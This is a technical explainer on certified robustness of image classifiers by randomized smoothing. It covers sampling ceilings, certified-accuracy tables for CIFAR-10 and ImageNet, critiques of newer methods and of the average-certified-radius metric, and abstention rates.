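With a count of 95,000, the allowance for chance reduces the radius only slightly, to 0.406 from the 0.411 it would be if pA were known to be exactly 0.95. With a count of 50,400, the allowance makes CERTIFY abstain. The class has a majority in the sample, but a class with a true probability of one half would get at least that many about 6 times in 1,000, and α allows only 1 in 1,000. CERTIFY needs a count of about 50,490 to return a prediction. If α were 0.01, a count of 50,400 would be enough, with a certified radius of about 0.0002.

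With probability at least 1 − α, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class and a radius such that g predicts that class throughout the ball of that radius around the image. The probability is over the sampled noise, so this guarantee holds separately for each image, including one that an attacker has chosen. The certificate applies to the ideal classifier g, which PREDICT only approximates, so PREDICT can still abstain on a perturbed image inside the radius.

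### What "approximate" certified accuracy means

Cohen and colleagues report approximate certified accuracy, the share of test images for which CERTIFY returns the right class with a radius of at least r. They call it approximate because any single certificate may be false. Images on which CERTIFY abstains never count as certified, so even at r = 0 the figure can be lower than the share that g classifies correctly.

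With α = 0.001 and 10,000 test images, CERTIFY issues at most ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues also give a correction. If Y of m images count towards the approximate figure, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the certified accuracy of g is at least

(1/(1−α)) · [ Y/m − α − √(2α(1−α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ]

With α and ρ both 0.001, the correction lowers a reported certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images to 48.0%. On 10,000 images, the correction is only about 0.2 percentage points. They judged the difference negligible and reported the uncorrected figures.

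### Different reasons to abstain

PREDICT abstains when the top two classes are too close for the sample to separate. CERTIFY abstains when it can't show that one class has more than half of all the answers, which is a stricter requirement when there are three or more classes.

Suppose f returns three classes with probabilities 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. With n = 100, the top two counts would typically be about 45 and 30, and PREDICT would abstain. With n = 1,000, they would be about 450 and 300. A fair coin would almost never produce such a split, so PREDICT would return the most frequent class, as it would for any larger n.

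CERTIFY abstains on this picture however many samples it draws, barring a sampling fluke less likely than α. As n grows, p_low approaches 0.45, so it stays below one half. Setting pB to 1 − pA treats all the other classes as a single rival with probability 0.55, which is more than the leader has. With the true probabilities, however, the theorem gives a radius of 0.125 × (−0.126 + 0.524), or about 0.05. So g is provably robust at this picture, and CERTIFY abstains only because it uses 1 − pA for pB. A version that bounded pB separately could certify the picture with enough samples. Cohen and colleagues chose the simplification because, in their experiments, the answers that did not go to the leader mostly went to one runner-up, so 1 − pA was usually close to the true pB.

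More samples help when the leading class has a true but narrow majority. If pA is 0.504, about 150,000 samples would typically be enough for CERTIFY to return a radius. But the radius would be tiny, since even knowing pA exactly would give only 0.0025.

CERTIFY can also abstain because its first step picks the wrong class. If two classes have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the less likely one leads among the first 100 noisy copies in roughly one run out of seven. In the second step, the classifier then assigns only about 45,000 of 100,000 noisy copies to that class, so CERTIFY abstains. Another run on the same picture would probably certify the other class with a radius of about 0.03.

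### The ceiling on the radius

CERTIFY can't return a radius above a fixed limit, however robust g is. The best possible result is that all n noisy copies receive the same class. If the class has probability p, the chance of this is pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the p for which pⁿ = α, so p_low = α^(1/n), and the largest radius is

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, α^(1/n) is 0.99993 and Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) is 3.81, so at σ = 0.25 the largest radius CERTIFY can return is about 0.95. This limit applies even to a base classifier that returns the same class for every image, whose true radius is infinite.

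The ceiling rises very slowly with n:

| Samples n | Largest radius at σ = 0.25, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.09 |

Certifying a radius of 1.0 would take about 218,000 samples, all with the same class. Changing α has little effect on the largest radius that can be certified. At n = 100,000, making α a hundred times smaller lowers that radius only from 0.95 to 0.92.

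The ceiling explains why published curves of certified accuracy fall gradually as the radius r grows, then drop suddenly to zero. For many images, f gives the same class on all or nearly all noisy copies, so their certified radii are at or just below the ceiling, and they no longer count as certified once r passes it. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, for example, certified accuracy is 25% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1.0. The zero is due to the number of samples and doesn't indicate whether an attacker could succeed at that radius.

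The largest radius that can be certified grows in proportion to σ, reaching 1.91 at σ = 0.5 and 3.81 at σ = 1. But f must then classify noisier images, so it misclassifies more of them or classifies them less consistently. Each noise level therefore has its own curve of certified accuracy, which drops to zero at a different radius.

### Cutting the number of noisy runs

Cohen and colleagues ran CERTIFY with 100,000 samples on one graphics card, which took 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take more than 1,500 hours. Researchers have therefore looked for certificates that take less computation.

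The mildest approach is to draw fewer samples for images that don't need them. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 10,000 samples per image. One chose a sample size for each image after a short trial run and used 5,883 samples on average. The other stopped when further samples seemed unlikely to enlarge the certified radius much, and used 7,281 on average. Both had almost the same certified accuracy at radius 0 as using all 10,000 samples for every image.

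The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the tester fixed n in advance. If the tester instead decides whether to stop early based on the counts so far, the failure probability can exceed α. Avoiding this requires a confidence sequence, a set of bounds that remains valid at every possible stopping point. Voracek's 2024 method includes such bounds, but the version that Park and colleagues tested used the Clopper–Pearson bound.

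RRISE avoids noisy runs at the time of use. It trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a clean image what share of noisy copies f would assign to each class. The training targets come from up to 10,000 noisy runs for every training image. RRISE then compares the surrogate's predictions with sampled lower bounds on a separate set of calibration images, and sets a single offset large enough to correct most of the overestimates. For a new image, the surrogate's top probability minus this offset takes the place of p_low. One run of the surrogate replaces thousands of runs of f, so the computation saved exceeds the computation spent on preparation after about 50,000 to 100,000 images.

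CERTIFY's failure probability is at most α on every image, whereas RRISE's guarantee holds only on average over images drawn from the same source as the calibration set. RRISE's failures may all fall on one type of image, and repeating the calculation gives the same false certificate again. An attacker's image doesn't come from that source, so the average guarantee doesn't apply to it. The certified ball also applies only to g's prediction. The surrogate's prediction should match g's at the original image, but it may change at a perturbed image inside the ball even though g's doesn't.

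The permitted failure rate is also much higher. The main experiments in *RRISE* allow 25%, for both the surrogate and ordinary sampling, whereas Cohen and colleagues allowed 0.1%. A stricter rate needs a larger offset. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the offset is 0.57 for a 5% failure rate and 0.76 for 1%. Since no probability is above 1, subtracting either offset leaves at most 0.43, which is below the 0.5 needed for a certificate, so RRISE can't certify any image at these rates. Yet the paper lists the same certified accuracy at radius 0, 33.91%, for every failure rate. By the paper's own definition, the figure should be zero at 5% and 1%, so it seems to count correct predictions whether or not they have a certificate. The headline claim that RRISE comes within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling is doubtful because it uses the same measure.

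Laplace-bridged smoothing, the method of Lin and colleagues, replaces most of the sampling with a formula. It treats the network up to its last layer as linear near the image and calculates how Gaussian noise in the image would spread the class scores. It then approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Drawing 100,000 samples from this distribution is fast because it doesn't require running the network. The algorithm counts how often the leading class has the highest probability, applies a Clopper–Pearson bound to the count and uses the usual radius formula. This took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for ordinary smoothing, and was up to 494 times faster on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

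However, the Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the chance error in sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and f's actual behavior on noisy pictures. Lin and colleagues bound part of this difference, but their bound contains an unspecified constant, applies when the spread of the scores is small, and isn't used in calculating the radius. Treating the network as linear is also reasonable only for small changes to the input, and at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of about 28.

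The paper's own results suggest that the gap is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing certified 8.4% of images correctly at radius 0 and none at radius 1.0. The reported figures for Laplace-bridged smoothing were 85.4% and 75.2%. A radius of 1.0 at this noise level requires f to give the same class for at least 97.7% of noisy copies. If f did that for three-quarters of the images, ordinary sampling would have certified nearly all of those images. So most of the new certificates do not appear to be true of the smoothed classifier g, and the radius is better read as an estimate than a proof.

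## What certified accuracies have been reached, and when is a comparison misleading?

The usual baseline for certified accuracy on large images is the set of results that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. They trained one smoothed classifier for each noise level σ and ran CERTIFY with 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001. For ImageNet they used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and certified 500 test images:

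| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

A shorter table at the start of their paper, which lists the best σ for each radius, wrongly gives σ = 0.50 and a standard accuracy of 57% for radius 2.0. With 100,000 samples, the largest radius CERTIFY can return at σ = 0.50 is 1.91. The 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 belongs to the classifier with σ = 1.00, whose standard accuracy is 44%. The shorter table therefore understates the loss of standard accuracy at this radius by 13 points.

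For CIFAR-10 they used a 110-layer network and certified all 10,000 test images:

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

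The low CIFAR-10 figures on the right are weaker results than they seem. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that answers "cat" for every picture is right 10% of the time. No perturbation can change its answer, so its certified accuracy is 10% at every radius up to the sampling ceiling. The 14% at radius 1.5 is only four points above that baseline, and the 8% is below it. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a constant answer would score 0.1%, so 12% at radius 3.0 is a much more substantial result.

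### The trade-off set by σ

Since the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA), certifying a radius r requires the leading class's share of the noisy copies, pA, to be at least Φ(r/σ). Leaving aside the small allowance for sampling, the requirement is:

| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 1.0 | 99.997% | 97.7% | 84.1% |

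More noise lowers the required share but makes each copy harder to classify. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, raising σ from 0.50 to 1.00 lowers the required share from 97.7% to 84.1%, but certified accuracy still falls from 37% to 33% because the network correctly classifies far fewer of the noisier copies. At radius 2.0, σ = 1.00 gives the higher certified accuracy, since σ = 0.50 can't certify anything there.

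The choice of σ also affects accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50 give almost the same certified accuracy, 42% and 43%, but their standard accuracies are 77% and 66%. Someone who cares only about radius 0.5 would probably choose σ = 0.25, giving up one point of certified accuracy for eleven points of standard accuracy.

Papers often report the best result at each radius across all values of σ. For the CIFAR-10 table, this gives 83%, 61%, 43%, 32%, 22%, 17% and 14%, but no single classifier achieves all of these scores. The one that labels 83% of unmodified images correctly has no certificates at radius 0.5, and the one that reaches 14% at radius 1.5 labels only 47% of unmodified images correctly.

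Running all four classifiers and keeping the largest certificate for each image would not solve this. A certificate at σ = 1.00 proves that the classifier with that noise level keeps its answer, but not that the selection rule would still choose that classifier after an attacker changes the image. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) note in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that early methods for adapting σ to each image usually broke the guarantee, though later ones are sound.

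Even so, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best σ at each radius when comparing training methods. They reason that a developer would first fix the radius of interest and then build the best classifier for it. This comparison is fair, provided the paper also gives the σ and standard accuracy behind each figure.

### Higher scores since 2019

Much of the later progress came from training the base classifier differently while keeping the 2019 certificate. Among the methods that Sun and colleagues compare, SmoothAdv adds adversarial attacks to training with noise, Consistency penalises a network whose predictions vary between noisy copies of an image, SmoothMix tries to correct overconfidence, and CAT-RS uses different losses for easy and hard images. Sun and colleagues built their own method to show a flaw in how the field measures progress.

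For each radius, the table below shows the highest figure from their main comparison of methods and the best 2019 figure. The standard accuracy is that of the newer classifier.

| Dataset | Radius | 2019 | Newer result | Training method | σ | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 69.1% | Sun and colleagues | 0.25 | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43% | 59.3% | Sun and colleagues | 0.25 | 76.6% |
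| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22% | 38.9% | Sun and colleagues | 0.50 | 59.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 14% | 29.0% | Sun and colleagues | 0.50 | 59.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 55.8% | Sun and colleagues | 0.25 | 64.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% | 44.0% | Consistency | 0.50 | 55.0% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 27.0% | Sun and colleagues | 1.00 | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 12% | 20.4% | SmoothMix | 1.00 | 39.6% |

These classifiers use the same two network designs as in 2019, so larger networks don't explain the gains. The figures may not be the highest reached, because the comparison leaves out smoothed classifiers that use a separate network to remove the noise before classification. Removing the noise first lets a developer start from a classifier trained on clean images.

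The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. Cohen and colleagues reported 42% certified accuracy for ordinary noise training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5. Sun and colleagues got 50.0% with nominally the same method, probably in part because they trained on four noisy copies of each image at a time. Their new method reached 59.3%, which is 17 points above Cohen and colleagues' baseline and 9 points above their own.

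The choice of methods to compare against can also make a method look better. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) present HyCAS in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*. HyCAS combines layers that limit how much they stretch their input with random noise inside the network. They write that it surpasses the leading certified defences. At σ = 0.25, they report 85.4% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. On ImageNet the figures are 72.3% and 55.6%.

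HyCAS has high standard accuracies, but its certified accuracies at radius 0.5 are below those in the table above, by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points on ImageNet. At radius 1.0, its best figures are 36.8% on CIFAR-10 and 41.1% on ImageNet, against 38.9% and 44.0% in the table. The main comparison in the HyCAS paper leaves out SmoothMix, CAT-RS and the method of Sun and colleagues.

The HyCAS figures at large radii have a more serious problem. At σ = 0.25, Dhar and colleagues report 22.9% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.5, which is six times σ. With α = 0.001, ordinary smoothing would need about seven billion noisy copies of an image to certify that radius, even if the network gave all of them the same class, so these certificates must come from something other than ordinary smoothing.

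The paper also certifies a radius equal to the gap between the top two average scores divided by four, which is valid if the whole network is at most 2-Lipschitz. Dhar and colleagues argue that each block of the network is at most 2-Lipschitz, and that any stack of such blocks is too. But Lipschitz constants multiply, so even two stacked blocks can have a constant of 4. Without a further limit on the stack, the certificate could overstate the radius many times over, and the large-radius results shouldn't count as proved.

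### A deterministic certificate for hair-loss images

Deterministic Lipschitz networks are usually certified without noise, but Dhar and colleagues list two of them, LOT and SLL, at two noise levels each when comparing them with smoothing. It is therefore unclear whether those results show how well the designs can perform.

A recent medical application gives a clearer picture of how the certificate behaves. A paper from November 2026, *Quantum-inspired orthogonal adapters for certifiably robust medical image classification*, adapts a certified ImageNet network, BRONet, to close-up images of the scalp. The company EigenOrbit developed the method with dermatologists in Trieste. Its announcement, which Business News This Week published, gives these results for diagnosing hair loss:

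| Method of adapting the network | Standard accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal adapter | 80.4% | 63.8% | 20.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.5% | 35.6% | 0% |
| LoRA | 71.5% | 31.6% | 0% |

Full fine-tuning retrains all of the network's weights on the new images, while LoRA trains a small correction to the weights. Either can increase the network's Lipschitz constant, which shrinks every certified radius even if the scores barely change.

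The new adapter consists of rotations, each acting on a pair of numbers. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the adapter leaves the Lipschitz bound unchanged whatever angles it learns. A layer with 2,048 values needs only 11 rounds of 1,024 rotations, or 11,264 angles, while a full matrix would have about 4.2 million weights. The design comes from quantum computing, but all the calculations ran on ordinary hardware.

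Full fine-tuning has slightly higher standard accuracy than the adapter, but the adapter has much higher certified accuracy. The radii are small, though. A radius of 36/255 is about 0.14, less than a third of the 0.5 customary in smoothing papers, and at 0.42 most of the adapter's certificates no longer hold. The 63.8% figure is not comparable with the best smoothing result on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, which is lower, because it comes from different images and classes and assumes a much weaker attacker.

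These are also the company's own figures. The images came from 143 patients, and the announcement lists patient-level validation as a next step. If images of the same patient were in both the training and test sets, accuracy on new patients could be lower. The team's attacks found no error within any certified radius. A valid certificate guarantees this, so the result supports the implementation more than the accuracy.

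### Average certified radius

A curve of certified accuracy is awkward to rank, so many papers reduce it to one number. The average certified radius, or ACR, is

ACR = (1/n) · Σ R(xᵢ), counting R(xᵢ) as zero when the classifier gets xᵢ wrong

In the ten-image example used to define certified accuracy, the radii of the eight correct images sum to 4.25, so the ACR is 0.425. ACR equals the area under the certified accuracy curve, because a correct image with radius R adds 1/n to the curve's height from 0 to R, or R/n to the area. Two curves with very different shapes can therefore have the same ACR.

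Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 smoothing papers published at major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten proposed a customised model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

Their main theoretical objection concerns a classifier that gives the same answer for every image. With K classes, the most common class accounts for at least 1/K of the test set. The constant classifier is right on those images, and all their noisy copies get the same answer, so each has the largest radius that sampling allows. Its ACR is therefore at least

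(1/K) · σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

where N is the number of noisy copies per image. This grows without limit as N increases. So for any target, however high, a large enough N lets a useless classifier exceed it.

The theorem is correct, but on datasets with many classes a constant classifier needs a very large number of noisy copies of each image to reach a high ACR. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and N = 100,000 copies, its ACR is 0.38, below the 0.534 that ordinary noise training reaches. It would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ copies to match 0.844, the highest ACR that Sun and colleagues report at that noise level.

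With two classes the problem appears at ordinary sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier on a balanced two-class dataset with one that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly. At σ = 1 and α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies per image | ACR of the constant classifier | ACR of the 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

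The ranking changes twice, although the classifiers stay the same. Beyond 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead, and at the usual 100,000 its ACR is about 1.91, against 1.26 for the 90% classifier. But at radius 1.0, with the same 100,000 copies, the 90% classifier has 100% certified accuracy and the constant one has 50%. The constant classifier has the higher ACR because its certified radius is 3.81 on half of the images, which more than makes up for having no certificates on the other half.

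### Easy images count for more

The radius formula also makes ACR unusually sensitive to images that the classifier already handles well. The slope of the radius with respect to pA is σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(pA)), where φ is the height of the bell curve. At σ = 1:

| pA | Gain in radius per unit of pA |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.99 | 38 |
| 0.999 | 297 |
| 0.9999 | about 2,500 |

Sun and colleagues calculate that raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius by about 0.7. For an image whose pA starts at zero, pA would have to rise to 0.76 to give the same increase. An increase that leaves pA below one half does not increase the radius, because CERTIFY issues no certificate for the right class in that range.

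They then checked whether training methods with high ACR favour easy images. For each method, they compared how strongly easy and hard images influence the network's weights during training, dividing the two groups at pA = 0.5. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, easy images had 0.45 times the influence of hard ones under ordinary noise training and 4.28 times under CAT-RS, the best existing method by ACR. The ratio for the other methods they measured was between 0.78 and 1.00.

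At the same noise level, CAT-RS raises average certified radius (ACR) from 0.562 to 0.757 but lowers standard accuracy from 68.7% to 62.3%. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns some difficult faces.

The pattern alone doesn't show that ACR caused it, since most of these methods don't optimise ACR directly. Their next experiment is more telling. They took ordinary noise training and changed it in ways that deliberately favour easy images:

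- Partway through training, they discarded every image with a pA below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ.
- They showed the network the remaining images more often the larger their estimated certified radius was.
- For noisy copies that the network already classified correctly, they searched for other noise of the same ℓ2 length that would make it fail, and trained on that.

The result matched or exceeded the best previous ACR on CIFAR-10. At σ = 1.0 it reached 0.844, compared with 0.815 for CAT-RS. At σ = 0.25 the lead was negligible (0.564 to 0.562), and the average over three repeated runs was 0.561. On ImageNet, a version without the reweighting step achieved between 85% and 97% of the ACR gains of the best earlier methods.

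Discarding images is the part that most directly tests the criticism, and its cost varied a lot:

| σ | Training images kept | ACR, ordinary → discarding | Standard accuracy, ordinary → discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% | 0.486 → 0.515 | 81.3% → 81.2% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 0.562 → 0.627 | 68.7% → 68.4% |
| 1.00 | 58% | 0.534 → 0.665 | 51.5% → 46.8% |

At σ = 1.00, discarding 42% of the training images closed almost half of the ACR gap between ordinary training and CAT-RS, but lowered standard accuracy by nearly five points. At the two lower noise levels, discarding hard images barely reduced standard accuracy, presumably because the network would have got many of them wrong anyway. The noise search reduced it more, by about five points at both of these levels when used alone.

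A higher average certified radius (ACR) can reflect real gains and doesn't always come at the expense of hard images. At σ = 0.50, the full method has 29.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.5, compared with 9.4% for ordinary noise training. Someone facing an attacker of that strength would want the full method, even though its standard accuracy is 59.3% instead of 68.7%. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii, but they object to a single number that doesn't show where the gain came from.

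### The distribution of pA

They propose reporting the distribution of pA over the test set instead. For each threshold p between 0.5 and 1, the developer reports the percentage of test images for which the base classifier correctly labels at least a fraction p of noisy copies. That fraction is estimated for each image from a large sample of copies, such as 100,000.

This lets a user predict certified accuracy for a different number of samples without running the network again. Suppose the user can run only 100 noisy copies per image, sets α = 0.01, and wants the certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for a classifier with σ = 1.0. An image then typically needs a pA of about 0.81. For the CIFAR-10 classifier that Sun and colleagues trained, 31.6% of the test images reach that value, so that is the expected certified accuracy. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, it is 36.5%.

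For one noise level, the distribution of pA holds much the same information as a detailed curve of certified accuracy, because each pA corresponds to a radius. Sun and colleagues show how to convert published curves. The new format removes the dependence on N and α but not on σ, since a pA of 0.9 means a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1.0.

Comparing classifiers across all thresholds also doesn't always produce a winner. One classifier is better only if its certified accuracy is higher at every threshold. The curves often cross, so a user choosing between classifiers still has to decide which radius matters. At σ = 0.50, the new method does well at high thresholds but is the worst of all those tested at thresholds below 0.75. At every noise level, ordinary noise training leads at thresholds from 0.5 to around 0.65.

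### How much of a difference is chance?

Certifying an image takes thousands of runs of the network, so researchers often certify only part of a test set. The result then depends on which images they picked. For a certified accuracy of p measured on m randomly chosen images, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/m )

Cohen and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 ImageNet images. The 95% confidence interval is ±4.4 points, so the accuracy on all such images could plausibly be between 45% and 53%. With 10,000 images, the interval would be ±1 point.

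False certificates add a separate, much smaller error. At 99% confidence (ρ = 0.01), Cohen and colleagues' correction for it gives a lower bound of 48.2% for the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy on the tested images, less than one point below the reported figure. The ±4.4-point margin comes only from the number of images, so using more noisy copies of each image would not narrow it.

Two classifiers certified on the same images are easier to compare, because only the images on which they differ matter. Suppose one certifies 245 of 500 images correctly and the other 255. If the first alone succeeds on 25 images and the second alone on 35, the difference is two points, with a 95% interval of roughly ±3, so the second classifier may not be better. If they had differed on only ten images, all in favour of the second, the same two-point difference would be convincing evidence that the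 second is better. Papers rarely publish the image-by-image results needed to check this.

Some published differences are even smaller. Sun and colleagues list ImageNet certified accuracies of 50.2% for Consistency and 50.0% for SmoothMix at σ = 0.50 and radius 0.5, a difference that would be one image in a sample of 500.

Certified accuracy also varies between training runs, because training starts from random weights. Over three runs of their method on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found standard deviations of up to about 0.4 percentage points. This is small compared with the error from testing on 500 images, but large enough to account for some of the differences between methods on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

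The formula also assumes that the images are independent. Scalp pictures of the same patient tend to be alike, so a classifier is likely to succeed or fail on them together. An interval calculated from the number of images in the hair-loss study would therefore be too narrow.

### Scores in different norms

The top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ strength of 8/255. The best smoothed classifier in the table of newer results has 59.3% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. These figures describe different attackers as well as different kinds of evidence, so the 14-point gap between them does not measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof.

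An ℓ∞ attacker limited to 8/255 can make changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so an ℓ2 certificate needs at least that radius to cover them all. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison by Sun and colleagues, the highest certified accuracy at radius 1.75 is 23.1%, which is the figure to compare with other results at ℓ∞ 8/255. The small network on the RobustBench list that was verified directly in the ℓ∞ norm reached a certified accuracy of 32.24%. Its standard accuracy of 44.73% is also slightly higher than the smoothed classifier's 42.0%.

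The 23.1% is only a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy against this attacker. An ℓ2 certificate is an inefficient way to measure robustness to an ℓ∞ attacker, who could not make most of the changes in the ball of radius 1.75. The classifier may be robust to all the allowed changes on many other images.

For larger images, the ℓ2 radius certified by randomized smoothing is too small to guarantee robustness to ℓ∞ changes. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so even an ℓ∞ change of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 6.1. The largest radius that the CERTIFY algorithm can return at σ = 1 with the usual settings is 3.81, so it cannot certify any image against all ℓ∞ changes of that size.

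Picture size also affects comparisons at the same ℓ2 radius. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the picture, moves each colour value by 2.3 levels in CIFAR-10 but by only a third of a level in ImageNet, where the pictures are larger. Certified accuracies of 59.3% on CIFAR-10 and 55.8% on ImageNet at that radius therefore don't represent equally strong protection. The datasets also differ in their number of classes, with ten in CIFAR-10 and 1,000 in ImageNet.

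### Guarantees of different strength

Cohen and colleagues compared randomized smoothing with a deterministic certification method by Wong and colleagues. Smoothing had higher certified accuracy at every radius when it used a 110-layer network, and at all but the smallest radii when both methods used the same small network. The deterministic certificates hold with certainty, while each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, a difference small enough that it hardly affects the comparison.

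The type of guarantee matters more for the less computationally demanding certificates proposed in 2026. RRISE, for example, offers only a marginal guarantee, which limits the failure rate averaged over images, whereas CERTIFY limits it for each image.

Suppose a classifier has 40% certified accuracy and the permitted failure rate is 25%, as in RRISE's main experiments. Let z be the share of images on which the smoothed classifier really is correct and robust at the stated radius. With a separate guarantee for each image, a false certificate can arise on at most 25% of the remaining images on average. So 0.40 is at most z + 0.25(1 − z), which gives a z of at least 20%. With a marginal guarantee, false certificates may cover 25% of all images, and z could be as low as 15%. (Both calculations ignore chance variation in the test set.)

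Most of the loss here comes from the 25% failure rate, not from the guarantee being marginal. At a failure rate of 0.1%, either kind of guarantee would leave z at 39.9% or more. A marginal guarantee with a strict failure rate would serve almost as well for a developer who wants only an average over a test set.

A marginal guarantee gives no assurance about any particular image or group of images. If the marginal rate of false certificates is 1%, every certificate could be false for a type of image that makes up 1% of the data. Testing more images from the same mix would confirm the 1% average without revealing the problem. A guarantee for each image keeps the chance of a false certificate at or below 1% for the rare type too, and it still holds if the images change, for example because a hospital buys a new camera.

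## What does the abstention rate add as the perturbation grows?

If a classifier has 40% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, the other 60% of its test images either get a wrong answer certified to at least that radius or get an answer, right or wrong, without such a certificate. Certified accuracy doesn't show how many images fall into each group. If the classifier abstains whenever it lacks the certificate, its abstention rate is the share of images in the second group.

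Papers plot two different curves under the name of abstention (or rejection). The abstention rate at radius r is how often a classifier declines to answer on unmodified images because it cannot certify its answer at radius r, plotted as r grows. The abstention rate under attack is how often a classifier with a fixed abstention rule declines to answer on images perturbed with strength ε, plotted as ε grows.

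The first curve can only rise. The second often rises and then falls, because a strong enough attack turns refusals into confident mistakes.

### Three shares that add up to one

At a given radius r, each test image x belongs to exactly one of three groups:

- The answer is right and R(x) ≥ r. The share of such images is the certified accuracy, CA(r).
- The answer is wrong and R(x) ≥ r. Their share is the certified-wrong rate, CW(r).
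- R(x) < r, or the method found no certificate at all. Their share is the abstention rate, AB(r).

No image can be in two groups or in none, so

CA(r) + CW(r) + AB(r) = 1

Raising r can move an image from the first or second group to the third, but never back, because if R(x) is less than r, it is also less than any larger radius. So as r grows, AB(r) never decreases and the other two never increase.

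Selective accuracy is the accuracy among the images that the classifier answers. It answers a share CA(r) + CW(r) of them, which equals 1 − AB(r), so

selective accuracy = CA(r) / (1 − AB(r))

as long as it answers at least one image. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, use the same ratio under the name "precision on certified examples".

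In the ten-image example, the two wrong answers had certified radii of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives:

| Radius r | Certified accuracy | Certified-wrong rate | Abstention rate | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 100% |

Selective accuracy can fall as r grows. It drops from 86% at r = 0.25 to 80% at r = 0.5, because the stricter requirement removes two right answers and no wrong ones. Requiring a larger certified radius makes the remaining answers more reliable only if wrong answers tend to have smaller radii than right ones.

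A second classifier labels the same eight images correctly, with the same radii, but its two wrong answers have radii of only 0.05 and 0.02. Its certified accuracy is the same as the first classifier's at every radius. At r = 0.5, it abstains on 60% of the images instead of 50%, and its certified-wrong rate is zero instead of 10%. Someone who treated abstention purely as a drawback would choose the first classifier, even though it abstains less only because it certifies one wrong answer.

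If two classifiers have equal certified accuracy at a given radius, each additional percentage point of abstention means the rate of certified mistakes is one percentage point lower.

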